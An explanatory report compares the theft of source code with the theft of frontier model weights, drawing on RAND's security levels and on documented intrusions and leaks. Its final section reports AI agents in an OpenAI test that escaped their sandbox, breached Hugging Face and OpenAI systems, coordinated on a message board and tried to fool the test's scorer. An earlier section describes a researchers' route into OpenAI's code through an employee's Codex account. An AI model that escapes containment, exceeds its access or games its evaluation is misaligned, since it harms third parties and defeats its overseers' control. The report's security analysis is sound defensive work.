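# Stealing source code and stealing frontier model weights: how the two differ

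## Source code, model weights, and what stealing each involves

Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build software. Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and together with the program that runs them, they make up the working model. Intruders, many working for states, have stolen source code from technology companies for decades. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The weights of these models are a newer target, and specialists disagree about how far the experience with source code theft applies to them. A thief who obtains them may skip years of research. The thief could also strip out the safeguards the developer trained into the model and distribute an unrestricted version, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field.

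### Source code and the repository

Programmers write source code in a programming language, and other software translates it into instructions that a computer can execute. A large product may consist of thousands of files that hundreds of people are changing at the same time. Companies therefore keep the code and its history in a repository, which developers copy to their own machines to make changes. A version control system manages the repository and records every change, so a team can return to an earlier version or find out who introduced a fault and when.

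Older systems such as Subversion keep the history on one central server, and developers take only the files they need. Git and similar systems give each developer a clone, which contains the project's entire history. Git's *About Version Control* explains that this avoids the danger of relying on a single server, because any clone can restore a server that fails. Microsoft's *Understand distributed source control* points out that storing so many copies is practical because most projects consist mainly of plain text and disk space is cheap. The security risk is that one ordinary developer's laptop may hold a whole project, including code that the team deleted years ago.

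Google, by contrast, had one central store of code that more than 25,000 developers shared, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, which gives figures from 2015. Over 80 per cent of its users reached it through a cloud service that showed them the whole codebase, while their own workspaces held only the files they had modified, fewer than ten on average. The system logged every read, and the company restricted some files, such as those with business-critical algorithms, but most of the repository was open to all its users. This arrangement reduces the number of complete copies and gives investigators a record of who read what, but an intruder with one developer's login could still read most of the code.

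### Weights, checkpoints and inference servers

Nobody writes weights by hand. Today's leading models are neural networks, in which information passes through layers of simple processing units, or neurons, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a weight as the strength of one connection between them. In the simplest case a neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training the network produces an output for an example from the training data, an algorithm measures the error, and every weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces it:

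new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

The network goes through billions or trillions of examples in this way. For a leading model, the first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

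Model weights are a very long list of numbers. Programmers have to read code to change it, but most people who use a model, inside or outside the company, only send it inputs and receive outputs. RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a developer can protect weights more easily than many other assets, by putting them behind interfaces that resist copying.

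A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, which developers make during or after training. Long training runs crash, so the software saves the model's state at intervals and resumes from the latest copy. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for making checkpoints smaller, they contain the weights, the state of the optimizer and other metadata. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Its state consists of running averages for each weight and takes up more room than the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives about 840 GB for a full checkpoint, a third of which is the weights. Training cannot properly restart without the optimizer state, as *DataStates-LLM* (2026) explains, but a thief who only wants to use the model does not need it.

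Checkpointing also puts weights in several places before any customer has used the model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that uses the memory of the training machines and their neighbours to hold records of recent changes, and sends the larger base copies to remote storage.

After training, the weights are copied to inference servers, which hold them in memory and run the model to answer requests. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured each step in the start-up of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. vLLM reads a configuration file, builds the empty structure of the network from it, and then copies the weights from checkpoint files into the memory of the graphics processors. Building the structure took about a tenth of a second regardless of the model, while the time to load the weights rose in proportion to their size.

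A service repeats this loading often. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists loading at the first start, after an idle period, when rising demand calls for more servers, and during recovery from a fault. A new server can take the weights from storage or directly from another server that already has them. The largest model tested in the paper has 1.6 trillion parameters and an 805 GB checkpoint. Because weights are routinely copied in bulk inside a data centre, a defender cannot treat every large internal transfer as a sign of theft.

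### What each needs before it is useful

A file of weights does nothing on its own. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model, one whose weights outsiders can download, as having four parts: the complete weights, the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, a full account of the architecture, and code that runs the model. A thief needs the same four things, but the other three are far easier to get than the weights. RAND lists only two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights, computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, and adds that the structure of the weights might reveal the architecture. Free programs such as vLLM run many kinds of model, though a thief might have to adapt one to an unpublished design.

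Training code is incomplete in a much more expensive way. It produces no model until someone supplies the data and the chips. RAND cited a reported $78 million in training costs for GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of 2023. It estimated the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A group that could afford to run a stolen model might therefore have no use for the program that trained it. (The source code of an ordinary product is another matter, since whoever holds it can often build and run the software on ordinary computers.)

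Algorithmic insights, which lie between code and weights, are techniques or know-how that improve AI systems, whether they are in code, in documents or in someone's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes network designs, methods of cleaning data, ways of refining a model after its first training, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its work. The category excludes the weights, although weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Since researchers put their methods into code, someone who copies an AI developer's repository may also obtain insights. But some of the most valuable insights fit into a few sentences and could leak through an overheard phone call.

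Stolen weights give the thief a capability at once, while a stolen insight can improve one generation of models after another. But the insight is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's preferences. Anyone who had stolen it before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained. Such advances add up. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

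### The four stages of a theft

Security specialists call the full sequence of actions in an attack the "cyber kill chain". RAND's catalogue of attack methods covers the part in which intruders reach weights, gain access to them and take them out. To compare the theft of weights with the theft of source code, it helps to divide each into four stages.

An intruder first enters the organisation's systems, perhaps with an exposed password, through a flaw in outdated software or with an employee's help. They then move from that first foothold to a machine or account that can reach the code or the weights. Next they collect the material, which for code involves deciding which repositories matter and for weights involves assembling a complete set of files. Finally, they exfiltrate the data, moving it out of the victim's systems.

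An intruder who breaks into a laptop with a clone of the repository already has access to the source code. Weights should take more steps to reach, because RAND's recommendations confine them to servers and bar them from laptops from the second of its five protection levels upwards. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) identifies two advantages, specific to weights, that a defender has when an attacker tries to copy them out. Weights are large, and the kinds of data that a model server handles are largely predictable. The attacker benefits from the very large number of legitimate requests that users send each day.

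Some cases fit this scheme only loosely. An employee with authorised access skips the entry stage and sometimes the movement stage. Distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs, skips every stage because it copies abilities without copying weights. For the remaining cases, this report compares code and weights stage by stage, since they may be similar at one stage and very different at the next.

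### RAND's scales of attackers and protection

How hard each stage is depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers by resources and skill into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5). It matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5), the protection that should stop an operation of that capacity.

| Level and attacker | Typical operation | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1, OC1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
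| SL2, OC2 | Opportunistic efforts by professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3, OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access |
| SL4, OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5, OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

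The levels are cumulative, and the assurance they offer weakens towards the top. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system would stop most operations of the highest class. RAND drew up the levels for weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later wrote a parallel set for insights, against the same five classes of attacker. A company can aim for different levels in the two sets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it judges the weights to be at greater risk.

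### The kinds of evidence

Incident reports are the best evidence that a method of theft works in practice, but they cover only thefts that someone discovered and disclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of known incidents probably understates what the strongest attackers do.

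Expert studies can include information that isn't in the public record, but they rely on judgment. RAND describes its scores for the feasibility of each attack method as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, and its experts agreed less about the most capable attackers than about weaker ones. Companies' disclosures add details that outsiders could not obtain, though each company chooses what to reveal.

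Calculations such as how long it would take to copy a model out of a network depend on their assumptions. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the server and can read the weights unencrypted, but cannot physically carry out a storage device. It also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. An attacker who had not yet reached the server, or who had an accomplice in the building, would face a different problem. Researchers can test some of these assumptions experimentally, but they use small open models, and the results may not hold for a frontier model many times the size.

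## What recorded thefts of source code show

Some of the best-documented thefts of source code happened at companies that sell software, online services and network equipment. Between 2009 and 2025, intruders broke into Google once, Microsoft three times and F5, an American network security company, once. Each victim published an account of the intrusion, but all the accounts are incomplete and leave out different information.

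### Operation Aurora

Google disclosed Operation Aurora on 12 January 2010 in *A new approach to China*, a post by its chief legal officer, David Drummond. In mid-December, the company had detected an attack on its corporate systems, which it traced to China. The intruders had stolen intellectual property. Similar attacks had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in businesses from finance to chemicals. Google believed that a primary goal was to get into the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the intruders had failed. They appeared to have reached only two accounts, and to have seen only subject lines and details such as the date the account was created.

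Aurora is usually described as a source code theft, but Drummond's post refers only to "intellectual property". It also doesn't explain how the intruders got in, how long they had been inside or how much they copied. The post is good evidence that a large technology company lost something it valued during a campaign against many companies. The later cases provide far more information about how source code is stolen.

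### Three intrusions at Microsoft

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' widely used network management software. Microsoft was one of the customers that installed the updates. While investigating, Microsoft (2020) discovered that someone had used one of its internal accounts to view source code in a number of repositories. The account did not have permission to change any code. Microsoft did not explain how the intruder had obtained the account.

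Microsoft (2021) gave a more detailed account when it closed the investigation in February. The intruder first opened a file in a repository in late November 2020. Microsoft noticed unusual activity in December and ended the viewing by securing the affected accounts, but the intruder kept trying, unsuccessfully, to get back in until early January. In nearly all the repositories accessed, the intruder ran a search and opened only a few individual files. The intruder had further access to a small number of repositories, and in some cases downloaded code. These few repositories held parts of Azure (cloud computing), Intune (device management for companies) and Exchange (email). The intruder did not reach all the repositories of any single product, and never saw the vast majority of the company's code.

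The intruder's search terms suggested they were looking for secrets, meaning passwords, keys and other credentials. Microsoft forbids its developers to put secrets in code and enforces this with automated tools. After the intrusion, it checked the current code and older branches and found no live credentials for its production systems. The older branches needed checking because a password removed years ago may still be in the history.

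In March 2022, Lapsus$, a criminal group known for extortion, publicly claimed to have taken portions of Microsoft's source code. Microsoft confirmed that the group had compromised a single account with limited access. Its security team was already investigating that account, and the group's announcement prompted the team to interrupt the operation. Microsoft did not say how much code the group took or when it got in. It said the tactics matched the group's usual ones, which centre on obtaining employees' logins.

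Midnight Blizzard took more steps to reach Microsoft's source code. Microsoft describes it as a Russian state-sponsored group and also holds it responsible for the SolarWinds compromise. In late November 2023, the group guessed the password of an old test account and used that account's permissions to get into a very small percentage of the company's email accounts, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff. At first, the group seems to have wanted to learn what Microsoft knew about it.

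Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) reported no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group had gained access to some source code repositories and was using information from the stolen emails to break into other systems. The company did not name the repositories in that post or say whether the group had copied any code or only looked at it. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers and Microsoft had shared with each other. The group also made up to ten times as many attempts to guess passwords in February as in January. Microsoft gave investors similar information in an amended regulatory filing of 8 March, according to the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner (2024).

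### F5

F5's BIG-IP products direct traffic to an organisation's applications and help protect them. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the American securities regulator, reports that the company learned on 9 August 2025 of an intrusion by a state-backed group. The group had maintained "long-term, persistent access" to the environment in which F5 develops BIG-IP and to a platform where its engineers share knowledge. It had copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed flaws that F5 was still working to fix. CyberScoop, a security news site, put the number of these flaws at 44. Some of the copied files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their systems.

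F5 did not disclose when or how the group had entered. In a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025), people briefed by F5 said the group broke in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet, contrary to its advice to customers. They said the intruders secured lasting access and then did almost nothing for more than a year. One of them explained that waiting works against companies that delete their logs after about a year, because the deletion removes the record of the entry. F5 declined to comment on the report, but its security chief conceded in the company's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) that its controls had been "uneven".

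The table compares the five cases using the victims' own accounts, except for parts of the F5 row. In that row, the entry route and start date come from the Bloomberg report, and the warning about how the group could use the code comes from the US government.

| Intrusion | Route to the code | Amount | Time before discovery | Complete or partial | Use of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Operation Aurora (2009) | Not in Google's announcement | "Intellectual property", no amount given | Start date not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
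| Microsoft, SolarWinds (2020–21) | An internal account with permission to read code | A few files from most of the repositories entered; some components downloaded | Weeks, counted from the first file viewed | Partial | Search for secrets; Microsoft found no live production credentials |
| Microsoft, Lapsus$ (2022) | One account with limited access | "Portions", by the group's own claim | Not in Microsoft's post | Partial, by the group's own claim | Not in Microsoft's post |
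| Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard (2023–24) | Information from stolen email | "Some" repositories, no amount given | About seven weeks from entry to detection; date of access to code not given | Access to some repositories; copying not confirmed | Not in Microsoft's posts |
| F5 (disclosed 2025) | Development environment, after entry through F5's own exposed software | Portions of BIG-IP code, plus details of unfixed flaws | More than a year and a half | Partial | No use reported by F5; the US government warned that the code could help the group find flaws and build attacks |

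The figures for time before discovery have different starting points. In the SolarWinds case, Microsoft counted from when the intruder opened a source code file, while the Midnight Blizzard figure starts when the intruder entered the network. An intruder may spend months inside a company before touching its repositories, so the table does not show that Microsoft caught one group faster than the other.

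### Broad access and small amounts

In both the SolarWinds and Lapsus$ cases, one compromised account was enough to reach source code. The SolarWinds intruder could use it to search several products' repositories because Microsoft makes its code viewable within the company. This lets developers learn from and reuse each other's work, but it also means that almost any developer's login may be enough for an intruder, who does not have to find the few people in charge of a product.

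The evidence that other victims worked this way is weaker. Most of Google's repository was open to all its users by 2015, but that was five years after Aurora became public, and the company may have changed who had access in between. Drummond wrote that Google had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its infrastructure. F5 did not disclose how many employees could read the BIG-IP code. The F5 and Microsoft cases show that attackers can also find useful material outside repositories. F5's knowledge-sharing platform for engineers held customer information, and Midnight Blizzard used old email at Microsoft to get to the code.

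None of the companies gave the size of the theft in bytes, but their descriptions suggest small amounts compared with a frontier model's weights, which can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The SolarWinds intruder usually opened only a few files per repository. Developers search for a term and open a few files many times a day, so this activity would have been hard to detect by volume alone. Microsoft has not said what made the activity look unusual.

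No victim reported losing a whole codebase, but thefts can be partial for different reasons, and some intruders may have wanted one. Microsoft interrupted Lapsus$ mid-operation, so the company's account doesn't show how much the group would have taken. The SolarWinds intruder had several weeks and appears to have been selective. The search terms suggest the intruder wanted particular strings of text and had little interest in most of the surrounding program, so a fragment could be as useful as the whole repository.

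### What the intruders could do with the code

Stolen code can help an attacker find flaws in a product and use them against its customers. This was the main concern after the F5 theft. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice from the programme that authorises cloud services for US government use, quotes the directive that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued the day F5 disclosed the theft. CISA warned that the group could study the code by reading it and by watching it run. The group could then find zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the maker does not yet know about or has not fixed, and build attacks that use them. CISA considered the threat to federal networks imminent and gave agencies a week to update their devices.

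The group had also taken F5's own notes on unfixed flaws, which would save it much of the work of finding flaws in the code. But such notes lose value quickly. F5 published fixes the day it disclosed the theft, and the flaws are no longer useful against customers who install the fixes. The source code remains useful for longer, since it may contain flaws that F5 hasn't noticed.

It is hard to establish whether anyone has used the stolen code in this way. A week after disclosing the theft, F5 had seen no sign of the files in public or on criminal forums, and no exploitation of the flaws described in them. In September 2026, it fixed a critical flaw in a BIG-IP component that controls access to companies' internal networks. *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw before the fix came out, and that more than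 15,000 installations of the component were exposed to the internet. CISA had feared an attack like this, but attackers also find zero-day flaws without source code by studying the finished product, so the attack alone does not show that anyone used the stolen files.

Intruders may also search source code for passwords and keys. The SolarWinds intruder looked for them in Microsoft's code and, if the company's check was thorough, found none that still worked on production systems. Midnight Blizzard found such secrets in email first and obtained source code afterwards, which suggests that intruders search repositories and other internal records together, using what they find in one to get into the next.

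An intruder who can change source code can do far more damage than one who can only read it. The SolarWinds compromise began when intruders altered a product so that customers received the intruders' code as an update. Microsoft found no changes to its own code, and the account involved could not have made any. F5 likewise found no evidence that the group had tampered with its source code or with the systems that turn it into finished software, and two outside security firms, NCC Group and IOActive, supported that conclusion. A company can give many people permission to read its code while restricting who can change it.

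The three companies did not report that anyone had used their code to build a competing product. Someone may have done so without their knowledge, but Microsoft and CISA described the code as a source of credentials or flaws that would give access to other systems. By contrast, someone who steals a frontier model's weights may want nothing further from the victim, because the weights are already the product.

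### Could an AI developer take Microsoft's view of secrecy?

Microsoft argued in 2020 that intruders who viewed its source code had not put its products at greater risk. Many employees can see the code, under an approach Microsoft calls "inner source" because it borrows practices from open-source projects. The company therefore does not rely on the code's secrecy to keep products secure, and it plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know what the code contains. It took the same position after the Lapsus$ intrusion.

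Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Open-source software applies a similar idea, since anyone can read its code and much of the internet runs on it.

Microsoft's argument concerns the security of products and does not imply that the code is commercially worthless. It also depends on keeping secrets out of the repositories, which explains why Microsoft checked them so carefully. As CISA's warning about F5 shows, a product designed to withstand attackers who know its code may still contain mistakes that the code makes easier to find. Microsoft's position is best understood as a sound rule for designing software, but weaker evidence that any particular theft did no harm.

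A software company can repair much of the damage from a source code theft. F5 replaced its cryptographic keys and certificates two days before it disclosed the theft, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Replacing them makes any stolen copies useless. Within a week of the disclosure, F5 had counted 24,000 downloads of the corrected software.

A developer that keeps its model weights private depends on their secrecy. In cryptographers' terms, weights are closer to a key, which must stay secret, than to a system's design, which can be public without weakening security. But a stolen key can be changed, and stolen weights cannot. The developer can train a new model, but the thief still has the old one, and the developer cannot update that copy. Monitoring, usage limits and account closures work only while the model runs on servers the developer controls, and a thief can remove the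 safeguards in the model itself. The developer might truthfully say that knowing the weights would not help anyone break into its servers, but the thief would still have the model.

Developers that publish their weights cannot rely on secrecy, so they have to decide before release whether the model is acceptable in anyone's hands. Microsoft's statement is true for them almost by definition, but the public can learn little from it about whether the release was safe.

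### What is missing from the record

Three of the five cases involve Microsoft, which may reflect its ability to detect intrusions and its willingness to write about them more than how often it loses code compared with other companies. Google mentioned at least twenty other targets of the 2009 Aurora campaign but named none of them. If most of those companies never published an account, the public record covers only a small part of what happened. That would fit the view of RAND's experts that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret.

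The law does not require companies to disclose every theft of source code. F5 reported its theft under a rule that covers only "material" incidents, meaning those important to investors, so a company that considers a theft immaterial has no duty to report it under that rule. Disclosure can also come late. F5 disclosed the theft 67 days after it learned of the intrusion, and the US Department of Justice had determined in September that a delay was warranted.

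A company's published account of a theft can change. In January 2024, Microsoft said it had no evidence of access to source code, but that statement was out of date by March. A finding of no evidence is also less reassuring when the evidence may no longer exist. F5 based its statements about unknown flaws on the logs available to it, and if the Bloomberg report is right, the group had waited so long that many companies would no longer have logs of the break-in.

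The 2023 start date for the F5 intrusion may well be correct, but it rests only on Bloomberg's anonymous sources. It looks better established than it is because several publications repeated it. Cassidy (2025), a letter from the chairman of a US Senate committee to F5's chief executive, cites Bloomberg for the date. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025) gives a period of at least 12 months and also appears to draw on Bloomberg's reporting.

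The public record of source code theft includes only intruders who were caught or who, like Lapsus$, announced themselves. Intruders who were never noticed probably stayed longer and may have taken more. Companies also rarely publish detailed accounts of attempts that failed before reaching any code. Without knowing how many thefts went undetected or how many attempts failed, nobody can work out from these cases how often an attack on a well-defended repository succeeds.

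## What leaked weights and break-ins at AI developers show

The best-known leaks of model weights came from copies that Meta and the French company Mistral had given to outsiders, not from break-ins. Intruders have also broken into AI developers, but the public accounts describe the loss of designs, documents, code and credentials rather than weights. It is unclear from most of these accounts whether the intruders could also have taken the weights.

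### Copies outside the developer

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers who applied for it. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case and gave them the weights so they could adapt the model to their own purposes. In March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The model then spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. One person asked Meta to add the torrent link to its page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

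Case-by-case approval let Meta check who received the model but gave it no control over the files afterwards. Each approved researcher could hold a complete copy, so keeping the weights from leaking depended on every recipient, and better security at Meta would not have helped. In a June letter published by the US Senate (2023), members of one of its subcommittees asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, how the company had assessed the risk of the release. They assumed that Meta could not get the model back, and asked how it would change its policies in view of LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

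Mistral shared its model with a much smaller group. It had retrained Llama 2, a later Meta model, so that it could quickly start work with a few selected customers. In January 2024, the resulting model appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected Mistral of leaking it on purpose, since the company often released models with little announcement. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer.

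The leaked copy was quantized, meaning it stored each weight with fewer bits. This makes the file smaller but somewhat lowers the model's quality. Even so, according to The Decoder, users' first tests mostly put Miqu level with or ahead of Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better. These tests are a rough guide, but they suggest that a leaker or thief can give up some precision and still have a model that people want.

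Mistral had also hidden a watermark in the copy. A watermark can help a company confirm that a file is its own, and perhaps trace the customer who had it, but it does not stop anyone from running the model.

A short list of recipients probably lowers the risk of a leak, but Mistral's model leaked even though only a few selected customers had received it. The two leaks are poor evidence of how hard it would be to steal weights that have never left the developer's control. Mensch described Miqu as an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", and a company would presumably guard its best model more closely.

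### Designs from a staff forum

In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of the company's AI designs from an online forum where employees discussed their work. CryptoSlate, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that the intruder did not reach any code or the systems in which OpenAI "houses and builds its artificial intelligence". The company did not report the break-in to the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote to its directors urging stronger measures against theft by China and other foreign countries.

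The intruder took algorithmic insights. A company can secure its weights and repositories and still lose such techniques through a chat system that most of its staff need to use.

By this account, the intruder did not reach the weights. That is clearer than what is known about the later incidents, but it relies on two unnamed people and covers only what the intruder did reach. Midnight Blizzard used information from stolen email to get into Microsoft's repositories months after first breaking in. Employees may also share passwords or keys in a staff forum, so an intruder who had stayed longer might have found a way further in.

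### The Ding case

Linwei Ding had inside access to Google, which he joined as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) adds that a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, and that he downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform.

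In January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but not the trade secret convictions. He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

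On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Business Today reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

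Ding's theft is better established than most of the losses that companies have announced themselves, because a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence at a trial. But a trial deals only with the charges, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether Ding's job gave him access to the weights of any Google model. An engineer who is allowed to read the design of a supercomputer does not necessarily have permission to copy the models that run on it.

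His method also suited documents better than weights. He moved his files over the course of a year, and a few thousand pages take up far less space than a large model. A company that overlooked such small uploads might still notice someone sending hundreds of gigabytes to a personal account. It is not public whether Google's controls would have caught such a transfer in 2022.

Ding's files were useful mainly to a company that, like Zhisuan, planned to build its own computing platform and train its own models. Someone who only wanted a finished model would have had little use for them.

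### From a help forum to OpenAI's repository

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron found a route to OpenAI's code through its public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. In *Hacking OpenAI*, Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini (2026) write that they gained control of the forum on 25 July. People can sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and a weakness in that arrangement let the researchers take over several employees' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

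Employees can connect these accounts to other services. Through one employee's Codex, the researchers reached OpenAI's main internal repository. To prove this without seeing anything sensitive, they opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it. They then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix the same day and later paid them $6,500, though it said its reward programme excluded tests on the forum itself.

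The whole sequence took less than 72 hours, although the team had started studying leading AI companies some months earlier. They also had help from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, which found that an image-processing component in the forum's software lacked certain security fixes. Even so, three people working for a few days are much closer to the lower end of RAND's scale of attackers than to a leading state agency.

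As in the SolarWinds case at Microsoft, an ordinary employee's account was enough to reach a large shared store of code. The employee had given Codex, an AI assistant, permission to work on the code, so anyone who took over the assistant's account had that permission too. Companies that connect such assistants to email, messaging and code create an access path that did not exist at the time of the older thefts.

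Jaiswal and colleagues do not establish whether they could have reached the weights. They believed the accounts could have given them access to other connected services, including email and Slack, but deliberately did not explore those. Permission to propose code changes does not include permission to copy a checkpoint. If OpenAI keeps its weights behind separate controls, as RAND recommends, the stolen accounts may not have given access to them. A real thief could still have searched the repository for information about where the weights were and who managed them, and could have copied algorithmic insights immediately.

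### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and inside OpenAI

In the same month, OpenAI lost control of some of its own models during a test. The company was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the agents got out through a service that supplied software packages. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and later went further into OpenAI's own systems. The table lists the main things they reached, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

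| July 2026 | Whose systems | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Hugging Face | 41 production servers, with full control of at least one machine |
| 11–13 | Hugging Face | Credentials for databases, cloud services, staff messaging, the company's private network and its code |
| 12 | A Hugging Face user | A private 731 MB file from another security test |
| 13 | Hugging Face | Four private code repositories, at least one with its full history |
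| 19 | OpenAI | Administrator access to a research cluster (a group of machines that software manages together) and 956 stored secrets |

At Hugging Face, the agents used stolen credentials to reach source code, as Midnight Blizzard had done at Microsoft. They took keys from the production servers, used one to join the company's private network and then copied repositories that outsiders could not normally reach. They gained administrator-level access to several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one server. They also made a change in one private repository and proposed adding it to the main code, but the change never became part of a product.

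No person had told the agents to steal anything. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had no evident reason to look for weights, so the absence of weights from what they took is weak evidence that the agents could not have taken them.

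The technical report does not say whether the agents could have reached OpenAI's weights. The cluster they took over supported the virtual computers on which agents carry out their actions. Models normally run on separate inference servers, so controlling that cluster would not necessarily have given access to the weights. But the report identifies only a few of the 956 secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring. The agents also obtained credentials for the service that manages identities and permissions in OpenAI's cloud. If any of these secrets or credentials gave access to stored checkpoints, an intruder in the same position could have started copying them.

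By 23 July, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model and its close relatives. It then put the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the keys that protected them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company is "further controlling access to model weights". These steps could have been meant to prevent theft or to stop OpenAI's own staff from running a model that had misbehaved. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also cut off researchers' access to the model.

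The clean-up shows that copies had been available in more than one place. On 29 July, six days after the lockdown, OpenAI shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had missed at first because the checkpoint was getting little use. Even a developer urgently trying to secure a model may need several days to find every copy.

Outside investigators have not settled whether weights were accessed. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the terms of their investigation excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its key findings, but the published report does not include a separate finding about access to weights.

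A similar question applies to Hugging Face, which stores models for other organisations. The agents had a working credential for its internal storage service and used it to search for datasets. OpenAI's report mentions private datasets and code but does not say whether the same credential would have opened private models. The largest file whose size the report gives is the 731 MB file, which is less than a thousandth the size of the 805 GB checkpoint in the *FlashBoot* tests. Moving that file does not prove that the agents could have moved a frontier model.

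OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team saw an agent using the message board about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on duty traced the alert to the test and let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents overloaded the package service in early July, and the resulting outage led OpenAI to discover that they had compromised it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the test on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

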